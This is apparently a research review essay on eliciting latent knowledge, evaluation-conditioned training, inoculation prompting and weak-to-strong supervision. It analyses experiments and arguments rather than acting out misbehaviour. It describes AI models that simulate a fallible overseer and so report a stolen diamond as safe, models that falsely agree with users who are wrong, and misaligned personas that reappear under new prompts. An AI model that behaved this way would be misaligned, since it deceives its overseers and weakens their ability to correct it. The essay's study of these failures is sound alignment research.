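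The center received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000. It judged them by looking for counterexamples, plausible situations in which a method would fail, so a method could lose the contest and still work in most real cases. The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* required every new entry to deal with the counterexamples the center had already posted. The center's *ELK prize results* (2022) discusses the series of labelers in a short passage headed "Extrapolate to better evaluators".

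### A series of overseers

Write H(n) for the judgments of the nth overseer. The overseers could be different people, or one person with more and more time to think and investigate. Evans, in *Predicting Slow Judgment*, a set of slides, gives an invented example of the second kind. Alice reads Mitt Romney's claim that he cut the size of the Massachusetts government. Her probability that it is true is 50% after 20 seconds, 40% after a minute, 20% after 320 seconds, 25% after 540 seconds and 0% after long research. (Even here the series wobbles, and the fourth judgment is further from the final one than the third.)

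The center grants that the judgments of H(n) become correct once n is large enough. The developer has the resources for overseers only up to H(N), so it trains the student on H(1) to H(N) and hopes that the student generalizes to the truth, or at least to H(K) for some enormous K.

Suppose first that the labels have no tags and each overseer labels only questions they get right. A direct translator then fits every label, but so does a simulator of H(M), an overseer more careful than anyone in the training data. That simulator would outperform every labeler, so the developer might well think the method had worked. But if some tampering can still fool H(M), the student will report that the diamond is safe when it is gone.

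Since both students have the same training loss, something else has to decide between them. The center assumes that training favors a student that is simpler, meaning that it takes less information to specify, and faster, meaning that it needs less computation per answer. The counterexample works if there is an overseer H(M) who

- is careful enough to agree with all the training labels,
- is not careful enough to catch all tampering, and
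- is simpler and faster to simulate than the truth is to translate.

The third condition is the questionable one. Simulating an overseer presumably gets harder as the overseer gets more careful, while the difficulty of translation stays the same, so translation should eventually become easier than simulation. Each better overseer also rules out some of the simulators that could still be fooled. When discussing a related proposal, the Alignment Research Center accepts that a simulator of people with extensive AI assistance might be too slow or too complex for training to find, but says that showing this would require a new argument. Nobody knows how good the overseer must be before translation becomes easier, or whether that happens before H(M) becomes good enough to trust.

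### Making the target hard to guess

In an online discussion of the original problem, one participant defended a version with overseers H1 to H100. In a simplified example, the student watches a video and sees H1's opinion on whether the diamond is still there. H1 is wrong 10% of the time. The developer has H100's opinion, which is always right on the training examples, but never shows it to the student. The student earns 1 point for agreeing with H1 when H1 is right and 10 points for correcting H1 when H1 is wrong. It loses 1,000 points for any wrong answer.

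A student that always repeats H1's opinion loses 99.1 points per question on average, while one that always tells the truth gains 1.9. But a simulator of H100 also gains 1.9, so the rewards don't favor being right over agreeing with H100. The participant asked how the student could learn to simulate an overseer whose opinions it never sees. Another replied that nobody shows the student how to translate either, and that models often acquire abilities nobody demonstrated to them. A third suggested that the student may learn to look a few overseers ahead, first to H5 and later to H10, if the developer keeps punishing it for imitating the last overseer instead of the next one.

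The first participant then proposed making the target unpredictable. The developer could reward the student for matching a randomly chosen overseer on each question, or a random committee of 50 experts from a pool of 100. There are about 10²⁹ such committees, too many to simulate one by one, but a student that can simulate the 100 experts needs only a voting rule to simulate any committee. And if the developer keeps the choice of overseer secret, the student again learns a blend.

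### Telling the student which overseer is speaking

The Alignment Research Center considers the opposite fix, which is to tag every label with n and make sure the data include the early overseers' mistakes. A simulator of H(M) and a direct translator that ignores the tag would then both fit the data badly, because they give the right answer on questions that H(1) labeled wrongly. The student has to learn a rule that turns any n into the nth overseer's answers, so the truth can come only from applying that rule to a very large n.

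The center objects that the rule must work for every n in the data, and the simplest such rule is probably a model of how the data was produced. Given a tag, this model infers what must have happened for that tag to appear, and predicts the label that would follow. It behaves badly if the tag could never have appeared, or if the most likely explanation for the tag is an accident.

For example, suppose that reviewers spend between 1 and 10 hours on each question and that the tag records the time, as in "10.00". The developer asks for "1000". Say the chance that a reviewer really spent 1,000 hours is one in a billion, and the chance that somebody dropped the decimal point from "10.00" is one in a million. Then

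P(1,000 hours | tag) / P(typing error | tag) = 10⁻⁹ / 10⁻⁶ = 1/1,000

and the student answers as a ten-hour reviewer would. If neither event were possible, the probability of the label given the tag would be undefined, as it is for a return that no recorded attempt achieved.

| What the student has learned | Fits the tagged labels? | Answer when the tag is "1000" |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translation, ignoring the tag | no | the truth |
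| Simulation of one overseer, H(M) | no | H(M)'s answer |
| A rule in which more hours always mean more care | yes | a 1,000-hour reviewer's answer |
| A model of how the data came about | yes | a ten-hour reviewer's answer |

The argument depends on the last row being simpler than the one above it, which the center says only "seems likely". I think whether it is simpler depends on the student. For a network trained from scratch with n as a number, like the chess models that blend a weak vector with a strong one, a theory of typing errors would add complexity without improving the fit. A pretrained language model has already learned about typing errors, budgets and how long people work, so the theory adds almost no complexity. The objection is therefore strongest for the students that are most likely to have learned the truth.

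Speed also counts against the third row. If a student with a fixed amount of computation can barely reproduce ten hours of a person's thought, it can't reproduce a thousand hours by the same method, however it interprets the tag. Allie had a similar limitation when asked to play at 2500 without search. If the student already had the answer that a thousand hours of work would reach, it could give that answer directly, but it would then be using its own knowledge of the truth rather than a trend among the overseers.

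### Earlier attempts to predict slow judgments

The Alignment Research Center compares the idea to an earlier proposal, "Turning reflection up to 11". Evans credits that proposal to Paul Christiano, who co-wrote the original report on eliciting latent knowledge. Evans lists the proposal as related to predicting "slow judgments", which people reach after long reasoning, research and discussion.

Arbital's essay *Implementing our considered judgment* contains an early form of the center's objection. It describes a hypothetical, very powerful program that predicts the next entry in a log of questions and answers. For a small share of questions, a person spends a few days working out an answer, asking the program any smaller questions that come up, and then adds the answer to the log. For the rest, the program predicts what the person would have said.

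The first version of this plan trains a program on random questions, nearly all of them gibberish. When somebody asks a real question, the program has to predict how a person would respond if 100,000 coin flips happened to spell out a sensible question about the methodology of science. That person might reasonably suspect that something was wrong, and it is hard to say what they would do.

The essay's remedy is to train on the kinds of question that people will later ask, which works because a person can answer any of them. It doesn't work for a tag such as "1,000 hours", because the developer would need labels from somebody who had spent that long.

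Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, tested tags for thinking time on real data. More than 800 people gave over 25,000 probability judgments, either on estimation questions (does a blue whale weigh less than 50,000 kg?) or on the truth of politicians' statements. Each person answered quickly, then had two further periods to revise the answer. The data recorded who made each judgment and how much time they were allowed, and the task for the algorithms was to predict the slow judgments.

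On the estimation questions, always predicting 50% gave a mean squared error of 0.138. The best method reached 0.098 with all the slow judgments in the training set, and another reached 0.112 with only about 3% of them. So quick judgments can substitute for many slow ones. But the training data always included some slow judgments, so this tests whether a student can predict judgments for a tag with few examples. It doesn't test tags beyond the range of the data.

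The researchers consider their dataset poorly suited for testing, partly because the fast and slow judgments were too similar. Their pilot study also found a problem with building a series H(n) out of thinking time. With more time, accuracy rose from 59% to 79% on estimation questions and from 56% to 65% on political statements. Yet on the political statements the squared error tended to get worse, because people's confidence grew faster than their accuracy. Even the best fifth of participants stopped improving after about 200 seconds. People searching the web for a few minutes are very different from the center's idealized overseers, but the result shows that developers would have to check that each overseer in a series is better than the one before.

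Evans and colleagues also predicted people's judgments using only the correct answer. If a statement was true, they predicted the average human judgment for true statements, and if it was false, the average for false ones. On political statements this had an error of 0.112, lower than the 0.123 of the best method that learned from the labels. On estimation questions it did worse than the best method. Knowing the truth can therefore help to predict careful people's judgments, which gives a student some reason to work out the truth even when its task is to simulate somebody.

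### "Roll to disbelieve"

The most developed reply to this objection comes from work on evaluation-conditioned training. This method gives the student a description in words of how its answer will be evaluated, varies both the evaluation and the description during training, and describes an ideal evaluator at test time. The researchers call the objection "roll to disbelieve", after tabletop games in which a player rolls dice to see through an illusion. The student may have learned which real evaluators the descriptions referred to, and may not respond as if an impossibly good one will evaluate its answer.

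The researchers distinguish two ways a student could use a description. It could use the description to look up the real evaluator in its model of the world, or it could simply believe what the description says. They expect some of the second, because it requires little. A student that is unsure how thoroughly its evaluator checks sources has already used the description as evidence if reading it makes the student more confident that the checks are thorough. They also don't think the two uses compete, since a student that can't find a matching evaluator will probably rely more on what the description says. They say they are still uncertain and that the problem deserves more attention.

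I find the first part of this convincing but too weak. Suppose the student knows the right answer to a trick question that every real evaluator gets wrong. If the student gives the ideal description a 20% chance of being accurate, and otherwise expects the best real evaluator, it gives the right answer a probability of about 20%, and its most probable answer is still the wrong one. Taking the description at its word "to some extent" changes that answer only if the student gives the description more than a 50% chance of being accurate.

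A partly believed description could still be useful when combined with the contrast between two tags. If the right answer has a probability of 2% under the best real evaluator's description and 20% under the ideal one's, extrapolating by the same difference in log-odds again (w = 1) raises it to 75%.

The second part of the reply relies on incentives, which apply only on the training data. Every description in training is true of some real evaluator, so a student that uses the description to look up that evaluator earns the same reward as one that takes the description as true.

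Pretraining offers a better argument for the researchers' side. The center's example of an accident fits a bare number well, since a stray "1000" looks like a typing error, but a full sentence about an evaluator who never makes mistakes doesn't. In the text that models learn from, impossible premises mostly come from stories, thought experiments and exam questions, and what follows usually accepts the premise. A model that had learned how that text came about would therefore continue as if the premise were true. Keskar and colleagues' model, which wrote suitable articles for invented web addresses, is a mild precedent. However, fine-tuning a model on data from real evaluators could weaken this habit by teaching it that the descriptions of evaluators refer to actual people.

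Experiments with stated reliability don't settle the matter, because the small models that Guo and colleagues tested paid little attention to a source's stated accuracy. A student like that would neither look up the evaluator nor trust the description.

### An experiment that could decide

To tell the two uses apart, researchers need questions that all the training evaluators get wrong and that the student would have answered correctly before fine-tuning. On other questions, both kinds of student could give the same answers, or a failure might only show that the student didn't know the answer. The researchers should then change how believable the description is while keeping its content the same.

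| Change | Student that looks up the evaluator | Student that takes the description at its word |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the stated time from 10 hours to 12, 100 and 10,000 | accuracy may rise at first, then falls back to the ten-hour level | accuracy rises or levels off |
| Add training documents saying that no reviewer ever works more than 10 hours | accuracy at "100 hours" drops | little change |
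| Add training documents about a new team that really does spend 100 hours per question | accuracy at "100 hours" rises | little change |

The last two rows are the most informative because the prompt stays the same and only the student's background knowledge changes. A rise and fall in the first row could have a more ordinary cause, such as a network that handles unfamiliar numbers badly. A shuffled-tag control can't distinguish the two kinds of student, since both need to have learned what the descriptions mean.

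## Experiments that put an ideal evaluator in the prompt

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct tests of an ideal evaluator described in words. The researchers, who also replied to the "roll to disbelieve" objection, put the description in a label at the start of each prompt. In one experiment the student imitated written answers, and in the other it learned from rewards.

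### Four slanted editors and an unbiased one

The first experiment trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on political writing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the training answers in the roles of four editors: strongly progressive, moderately progressive, moderately conservative and strongly conservative. The prompts came in pairs that set the same task from opposite political sides. Progressive editors gave strong answers to progressive prompts and weak answers to conservative ones, and conservative editors did the reverse.

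One student trained on 6,300 of these answers without labels. A second trained on the same answers with a label that named and described the editor. A third, the shuffled-tag control, trained on the same answers with those labels assigned at random. At test time, the second and third students got a label that neither had seen, "UNBIASED", with a sentence about treating all perspectives with equal rigor. Claude Haiku 4.5 then judged whether each of 1,350 new pairs of answers was consistent or favored one side.

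| Model | Even-handed pairs | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, before this training | 82.0% | 8.7% |
| Trained without labels | 49.8% | 3.8% |
| Trained with shuffled labels | 49.4% | 3.5% |
| Trained with correct labels | 64.8% | 0.5% |

Correct labels raised even-handedness about 15 points above both controls, averaged over five training runs. The student trained on shuffled labels had the same "UNBIASED" description in its prompt at test time and did not improve, so the gain depends on what the student learned about the labels in training. Harris and colleagues use the numbers only to judge the direction of the effect, not its size, because the judge and the model that wrote the training answers are from the same family, and the judge may favor a familiar style.

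The scores near 50% may come from students answering from the blend. If the four editors were equally common, a student without useful labels would give a strong answer about half the time and a weak answer the other half, whichever side the prompt took. Two answers chosen that way match in half of all pairs, so that student would score about 50%, as would one that ignored the new label and fell back on the blend. The student with correct labels scored higher, so it was not just doing that.

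### Recovering what the training had damaged

The original model was more even-handed than any of the students, so a developer who cared only about balance would have done better to skip the training. Training on slanted answers without labels lowered even-handedness by 32 points, and correct labels prevented 15 points of that drop.

Harris and colleagues reply that the original model was never trained on the slanted data, so its score doesn't show whether their method can cope with such data. That is a fair answer if a developer needs the training for some other reason and has only slanted examples. (The students did refuse less often than the original model.) But the result then shows only that a label can protect or recover a behavior the model already had from earlier training on other people's feedback, not that a label can produce answers better than any the model was trained to give.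 Testing that would require a task on which the original model does badly.

It is also unclear how the label worked. The student may have understood "UNBIASED" and applied it. It may have placed the new label midway between the progressive and conservative ones. Or it may have tied each slant so closely to its label that any unfamiliar label brought back the original model's behavior. The shuffled control can't rule out this last possibility, because that student had no slant tied to a label, so a new label would not have removed one. Testing an equally new but irrelevant label, such as "NIGHT EDITOR: works after midnight", would help to distinguish these explanations. If it raised even-handedness as much as "UNBIASED" did, the meaning of "UNBIASED" would have contributed little.

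The researchers were asked whether the experiment extrapolates to a better evaluator or only interpolates between the ones in the data, and they answered that it does both. "Unbiased" lies between the editors on a scale from left to right, but beyond all of them on a scale from more bias to less. Both descriptions are correct, but having editors on both sides of "unbiased" makes the task much easier. If the editors sit at −2, −1, 1 and 2, a student that has learned this scale can find 0 without having learned what bias is. Evaluators who differ in skill don't usually fall on both sides of the truth, since a novice and an expert who both miss a tumor, for example, err in the same direction.

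### Checking sums for a suggestible evaluator

The second experiment used reinforcement learning. Each prompt gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a one-digit addition problem and a user's answer, which was wrong about half the time. The model had to say whether the user was correct. A program calculated the reward, imitating evaluators who varied in how easily agreement swayed them.

The program used a number s, the evaluator's suggestibility. If the user's answer was wrong, the model earned 1 for pointing this out and s for agreeing. If the user's answer was right, the model earned the larger of 1 and s for agreeing, and nothing for disagreeing. In training, s varied between 0.5 and 1.5, and the label gave s as a percentage of 1.5. At test time, the label was "Suggestibility Level = 0%".

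| Model | False agreement | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| Trained without labels | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Trained with shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Trained with correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The original model's two figures add up to exactly 100%, so the first column probably gives false agreement as a share of all replies. Harris and colleagues call it a false-positive rate, which normally means the share of wrong answers that the model accepted. If the column is a share of all replies, the original model accepted about 95% of the wrong answers, and the student with correct labels still accepted about 43%.

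That average covers nine students that Harris and colleagues trained with correct labels, changing only the random seed. Six learned to follow the label closely, but the other three still agreed nearly as often as the original model. If those three had false-agreement rates of around 45%, the other six averaged about 10%. A developer who trained only one student would have had a one-in-three chance of getting one that failed this way.

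### Half of the training already rewarded honesty

The label "0%" was new but required no new behavior. When the user is wrong, an honest reply earns 1 under every label, so it is the better reply whenever s is below 1.

| Label | s | Reward for honesty about a wrong answer | Reward for false agreement | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 17% | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 | no |
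| 33% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | yes |
| 50% | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | yes |
| 67% | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 100% | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | yes |

According to the paper's appendix, the researchers chose training labels uniformly between 33% and 100%, so honesty earned the highest reward in about half of the training examples. A student could learn "be honest below 67%, agree above it" from these examples and apply the same rule at 0%. It would have to handle unfamiliar numbers, but it wouldn't have to work out what a stricter evaluator rewards, because stricter evaluators in the training data had already rewarded honesty.

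The uniform range of s also explains the results of the two controls. Averaged over that range, false agreement earns 1, the same as honesty, so a student without useful labels gains nothing by changing how it replies to wrong answers. Both control students ended up with almost the same rate of false agreement as the original model. A student that follows correct labels perfectly earns an average of 1.125 when the user is wrong, only an eighth more than if it ignored them. This small incentive may be part of the reason three students never learned to use the label.

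According to the appendix, the researchers tested the student every 50 steps at s = 0.25, a label of 17%, and used the results to choose which saved version to keep. That label lies inside the range they had held out of training, so they used strict evaluation to select the student even though no reward came from such a strict evaluator. This is easy with sums, but a developer whose best evaluator is suggestible cannot run such a test.

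Restricting s to values between 1 and 1.5 would make the experiment harder. False agreement would then earn at least as much reward as honesty under every training label, and the student would have to infer from the shrinking reward that a much stricter evaluator would prefer honesty. It would probably fail, because with only two possible replies the best one never changes in training, so the student can ignore the label without losing reward. A task with graded answers would be a fairer test. If the best amount of flattery in an essay fell steadily as evaluators became stricter, the training data would at least contain a trend the student could extrapolate.

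### Controls that are still missing

The most important missing comparison is with a student trained only on the best evaluator's data. In the second experiment, a developer could keep only the examples with s below 1. Every remaining reward would favor honesty, and the student would need no label. Anyone who can label evaluators by their suggestibility can also discard the suggestible ones, so the method has to do better than training on the filtered data to be useful. In the first experiment, the equivalent is to train on the two moderate editors alone. The researchers have agreed that they need such a comparison.

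Filtering won't always work best, because when strict evaluations are scarce, the student may learn things from the other examples that it can't learn from so few strict ones, as the Decision Transformer did from low-scoring attempts on Breakout. Neither experiment was short of data, though. One-digit sums with the researchers' offsets allow at most 567 different questions, and the training set had 2,560 examples.

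The second missing control is a student trained with arbitrary labels, such as "editor 1" to "editor 4", instead of descriptive ones. Shuffling the labels shows that they have to match the evaluations, but not that the student used the meaning of the words, since arbitrary labels would carry the same information about the training answers. At test time, "editor 5" wouldn't describe any evaluator, so any improvement under that label would come from the student's response to an unfamiliar label.

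In the second experiment, each label is a percentage under the heading "Suggestibility Level", and the student may have used only the order of the numbers. Training a student on a reversed scale would show whether it did. The heading would stay the same, but 33% would mark the most suggestible evaluators and 100% the strictest. A student that followed only the numbers would then falsely agree at 0%. One that understood the heading might be honest at 0%, or might at least learn the reversed scale more slowly.

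Both experiments also used perfectly accurate labels, because the researchers had created the evaluators themselves. Harris and colleagues accept that real labels will contain mistakes, which a student may learn too. They argue that describing how you gave feedback is still easier than giving the right feedback. This is plausible when the evaluator is a program with a known setting, but less so when it is a person. If a company labels its graders' work "checked every calculation" and they actually checked half, the student will learn to associate the phrase with half-checked work. If the developer then uses the same phrase to describe an ideal evaluator, the student will take it to mean less checking than the developer intended.

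A search found no replication of either experiment by another team, and Harris and colleagues present them as small proofs of concept.

### Describing the flaw and then dropping the description

Inoculation prompting, which Harris and colleagues discuss as a close relative of their method, has been tested much more. The developer adds an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the bad behavior in the data, trains as usual, and removes the instruction afterwards. Harris and colleagues instead describe a good evaluator in the prompt at test time. Two teams independently developed inoculation prompting and published it in October 2025.

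In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary training taught the model both habits. When every training prompt began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English once that instruction was removed, but still often used capitals. Their explanation is that the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training puts less pressure on the model to use Spanish in general. The instruction acts like a source tag, tying the unwanted Spanish to a cause that will be absent at test time.

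They also used the method against emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow kind of bad behavior, such as writing insecure code, starts to misbehave in unrelated conversations. The training prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" nearly eliminated the effect, as did a prompt describing code with subtle errors. A similarly worded prompt that didn't mention the errors did not work, and neither did a meaningless string, so the prompt's meaning mattered here. The evaluation-conditioned experiments lack this comparison between arbitrary and descriptive labels.

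Training can give a name the necessary meaning. Tan and colleagues first taught a model that "Alice" answers in capitals and "Bob" answers in Spanish. They then trained it on capitalized Spanish answers, with one of the names in the prompt. "You are Bob" suppressed the Spanish about as well as a direct instruction, but "You are Alice" suppressed the capitals less effectively. An arbitrary tag can therefore suppress a behavior once the model has learned how the tag's owner behaves, though not reliably.

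Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, ran a test that more closely parallels the experiment with sums. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on greatest common divisor problems in which the user was always right and the answer always praised the user. The model learned to agree with users who were wrong. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts reduced this, with a small loss of accuracy on the task. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective, and unrelated instructions such as "Answer in English" also worked poorly.

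Wichers and colleagues found that a prompt usually worked better if it already produced the bad behavior before training, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four tests. A similar check would suit evaluation labels, since a developer can easily test whether the original model responds at all to the description of an ideal evaluator. The method fails when no prompt produces the behavior. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Inoculation Adapters* with a cipher the model couldn't yet write, hate speech it refused to write, and a model that followed instructions poorly. They got better results in those cases by training the behavior into removable extra weights, which they attached during training and then discarded.

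### The flaw can return under a new prompt

Removing the instruction hides the flaw but may not erase it. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt. The model behaved well with no prompt but gave misaligned answers when told that it was "a maximally truth-seeking AI". The same words had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code. In another test, the training prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", and telling the model never to adopt unexpected characters also brought back the unwanted persona.

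This is worrying for evaluation-conditioned training because the label for an ideal evaluator has the same form as the training labels but a different meaning. If students respond to the form, the ideal label could bring out the flaws it should remove. The method has an advantage over inoculation, which usually puts the same sentence before every example, so the student can respond to its general appearance. Evaluation labels vary, and a student has to use their content to predict the answers or earn the rewards. The label sweeps in Harris and colleagues' experiments support this, since behavior changed with the label's content and, in the political experiment, was best under the label not seen in training.

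Dubiński and colleagues found that the problem was often smaller when a model trained on its own answers. After GPT-4.1 trained on its own false trivia answers, it gave no misaligned answers under harmless or opposite prompts. Under the exact training prompt, 11.6% of its answers were still misaligned, compared with 21.6% after training on another model's answers. Qwen3-32B did not benefit in the same way. The experiment with sums also trained a model on its own replies, while the political experiment used text from a different model.

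Similarity of wording only partly predicts which prompts will bring a flaw back. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, inoculated Qwen2.5-7B against five kinds of bad advice. Misaligned answers averaged 1.2% with no system prompt (the standing instruction before a conversation) and 48.1% with the training prompt. Across a range of other prompts, the rate had a rank correlation of 0.89 with how closely the model's activations resembled those from training, and 0.67 with similarity of wording. Before using an evaluation label such as "UNBIASED", a developer could make the same measurement to see whether the student represents it much as it represents the slanted labels.

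Some of the benefit of inoculation may come from the change of prompt itself. In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) repeated seven earlier set-ups and found that even a fixed, irrelevant prompt can tie what the model learns to that prompt, so that the learned behavior shows up less under other prompts. The same process could have returned Llama to its original behavior under an unfamiliar label. It can suppress good habits as well as bad ones. Rewording the instruction from example to example brought back the good habits but also tended to bring back the bad ones.

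A few clean examples may be a better remedy. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) studies data in which most examples combine a wanted and an unwanted behavior. It shows the model a small set of examples, in varied contexts, without the unwanted behavior. This suppresses that behavior more widely and preserves more of the wanted one. Harris and colleagues' method could use clean examples in the same way. A developer with even a few dozen balanced political answers could put them under the "UNBIASED" label, so that the label's effect would no longer depend entirely on how the student interprets the word.

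Harris and colleagues leave a comparison with inoculation prompting to future work, but a first version would need no further training. Their labeled students already learned to connect each flaw with a description, so running them with no label would be a form of inoculation prompting. Comparing those scores with the scores under the description of an ideal evaluator would show how much that description adds.

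## Combining weak supervisors of graded strength

If a developer describes an ideal evaluator in words, the student has to interpret the description. When the labelers are models, the developer could instead specify the evaluator by its size, since model sizes are known and larger models usually make better supervisors. A student could learn from supervisors of four sizes, with the size attached to every label, and the developer could then ask it to answer as a larger fifth supervisor would. Most research on several weak supervisors instead merges their labels, or picks one label per question, before training the student.

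Merging can help or hurt. Suppose three supervisors answer yes/no questions correctly 75%, 75% and 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. A majority vote is right 86% of the time, which beats all three. If they are right 60%, 70% and 90% of the time, the vote scores only 83%, and the developer would do better to use the best supervisor alone. When mistakes are independent, the best rule is a weighted vote that gives a supervisor with accuracy a the weight

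log(a / (1 − a))

In the second case the weights are 0.4, 0.8 and 2.2, so the best supervisor outweighs the other two combined and merging adds nothing. Nobody has true labels for the questions the student will train on, so these accuracies have to be estimated from other evidence.

### Evidence from questions with known answers

Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *EnsemW2S*, estimate reliability on easier questions. They adapt boosting, an older method that trains a series of models, each concentrating on what the earlier ones got wrong. A small language model learns from labeled questions, and the program notes which tokens of the answers it mispredicts. A second copy trains on a sample in which those tokens come up more often, and so on for up to five copies. Copy t gets the weight

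αₜ = log((1 − εₜ) / εₜ) − log((1 − ε₀) / ε₀)

where εₜ is its error rate, counting previously missed tokens more heavily, and ε₀ is the error rate before fine-tuning. A copy that is no better than the original model gets no weight. The copies then answer new questions jointly. For each token, the program adds up their predicted probabilities using these weights and draws the next token from the result. The student trains on the joint answer and isn't told what each copy contributed.

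With 3-billion-parameter supervisors and a 7-billion-parameter student, the supervisors' joint answers worked better than a single supervisor's answers. The table shows how much of the remaining gap to a student trained on true labels the joint answers closed.

| Questions | Same difficulty as the supervisors' training data | Harder |
|---|---|---|
| Science exams (ARC) | 74% | 22% |
| Cause-and-effect relationships (Quartz) | 82% | 57% |
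| Mathematics | 71% | 77% |

On two of the three datasets, the benefit shrank when the questions were harder than those on which the supervisors had earned their weights.

*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) rates each label instead of each supervisor. A small network uses the supervisor's activations at the end of its answer to estimate the probability that the answer is right. The network trains on a dataset with known answers, then scores the supervisor's labels on other datasets. The student trains on the highest-scoring labels, without access to the scores.

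With a 0.6-billion-parameter supervisor and a 14-billion-parameter student, this averaged 87.1% accuracy on five sets of multiple-choice questions. The same number of true labels gave 87.0%, and randomly chosen weak labels gave 86.0%. Keeping only labels on which two supervisors agreed gave 85.1%, worse than choosing at random, although agreement helped in another model family. The trust score would also make a natural quality tag. A developer could keep every label, show the student each label's score, and ask for a score of 1 at test time.

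The main method uses one supervisor, but Uzunoğlu and colleagues also tested a chain of increasingly large ones on chess puzzles. Each trained student labeled puzzles for the next larger model, with the filter applied at every step. The final model, with 14 billion parameters, solved 48.2% of test puzzles. It solved 44.1% when it learned directly from the smallest supervisor, 46.1% when it learned from an 8-billion-parameter one, and 40.0% when it trained on an equal number of true labels.

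Weak labels could beat true ones here because the filter chose different puzzles, mostly easier ones. On the puzzles the filter chose from the smallest supervisor, training with the official answers gave a score of 43.6%, close to the 44.1% with the supervisor's own moves. Each student in the chain saw labels from only one supervisor, so none could learn how answers change as supervisors improve.

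### Evidence from agreement

Supervisors from different model families can also check one another. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used three or five small models to judge whether answers to science questions were right. The supervisors' accuracies ranged from 68.5% to 73.1%. In the simplest version, the student fits every supervisor's label without a tag for its source, which amounts to fitting the average label.

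The Bayesian version treats the supervisors as a small sample from a wider range of opinion, and the student tries to predict that range. For each possible answer k, the student outputs an amount of evidence αₖ, and its probability for that answer is αₖ divided by the total evidence α₀. The main term of the loss, −log(αₖ / α₀), is the ordinary training loss. The method differs from ordinary training mainly in a second term, which penalizes evidence for any answer a label contradicts, so conflicting labels leave the student less certain. The student still doesn't know which supervisor gave which label.

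The table gives the student's accuracy with and without the confidence term, a term from the original weak-to-strong experiments that reinforces the student's own predictions. Training on true labels gave 89.8%.

| Labels used | Without confidence term | With confidence term |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the three supervisors | 80.8% | 84.1% |
| Three, averaged | 81.6% | 83.1% |
| Three, Bayesian | 81.9% | 85.0% |
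| Best of the five supervisors | 83.2% | 84.3% |
| Five, averaged | 83.2% | 85.3% |
| Five, Bayesian | 83.1% | 86.6% |

Without the confidence term, which gives weight to the student's own predictions, none of the tested ways of combining five supervisors did better than using the best one alone. The Bayesian method had an advantage only when the term was included.

*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement to decide which labels to train on. The student grades each step of an argument about whether switching off one gene affects another. A 32-billion-parameter model judges every step under three prompts. Three smaller models, with 1.7, 4 and 7 billion parameters, each try several times to complete the argument from that step, and the step's label depends on how often they reach the known answer. A majority vote merges the labels, and the student receives only the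 merged labels.

The method then measures how much the sources agree on a step and on the 20 steps most similar to it. Training only on steps that scored high on both measures used about 62% of the labels and lost almost no accuracy on a cell type that was not in the training data. Using all the sources gave an average F1 score of 68.5%, versus 66.9% for a single source.

The three smaller supervisors differ in size, but a larger one may not label steps better. It might recover from a wrong step that would lead a smaller model to a wrong conclusion, so the step would be marked correct. The vote would hide this difference, but a student that saw each supervisor's size could learn it.

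### Evidence from the student

A strong student may already know enough to judge its supervisors. Liu and Alahi (2024), in *Co-Supervised Learning*, rely on this to choose among specialists. They divided the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard image collection, among two supervisors, then four, then eight. With eight, each supervisor has learned only 125 classes and can't correctly label an image from any other class, so a vote among them would usually fail.

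The student first trains on labels from a generalist. For each image, the method then picks the specialist whose answer is closest to the student's current prediction, and the student trains on that specialist's label. For example, the student might recognize a bird without being sure of the species, which a bird specialist could supply. The method repeats this with narrower specialists and drops labels that differ too much from the student's predictions.

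If images had been assigned to specialists perfectly, each doubling of the number of specialists would have raised the labels' accuracy by more than five percentage points. The method achieved about two thirds of that gain. With eight specialists, the student's PGR was more than 15% higher than with a single generalist. The student received the chosen label but was not told which specialist it came from.

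Sometimes a source tag is redundant because the student can infer the supervisor from the question. In one experiment in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), four 4-billion-parameter models, each specializing in one kind of puzzle, train one student twice their size. Each specialist supervises only its own kind of puzzle.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAVEN, a method that learns a weight for each supervisor while training the student. It is meant for data unlike what the supervisors trained on. Jeon and colleagues tested ordinary weak-to-strong training on images with 19 kinds of damage, such as blur and noise, and found that the student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of them. Supervisors with similar accuracy on familiar data also differed more on unfamiliar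 data, so finding a good one matters more there.

RAVEN starts by weighting all the supervisors equally and training the student only on examples where they all agree. It then uses all the examples and alternates between two steps. In the first, it trains the student toward the weighted average of the supervisors' labels, without giving it the individual labels. In the second, it adjusts the weights to bring that average closer to the student's predictions.

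| Unfamiliar data | Average supervisor | Student, equal weights | Student, RAVEN | Student, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wild animals at new camera sites | 43.8 | 49.4 | 52.8 | 94.8 |
| Tumor tissue from new hospitals | 66.9 | 72.2 | 73.7 | 97.9 |
| Satellite images from another period | 26.2 | 27.5 | 29.5 | 59.7 |
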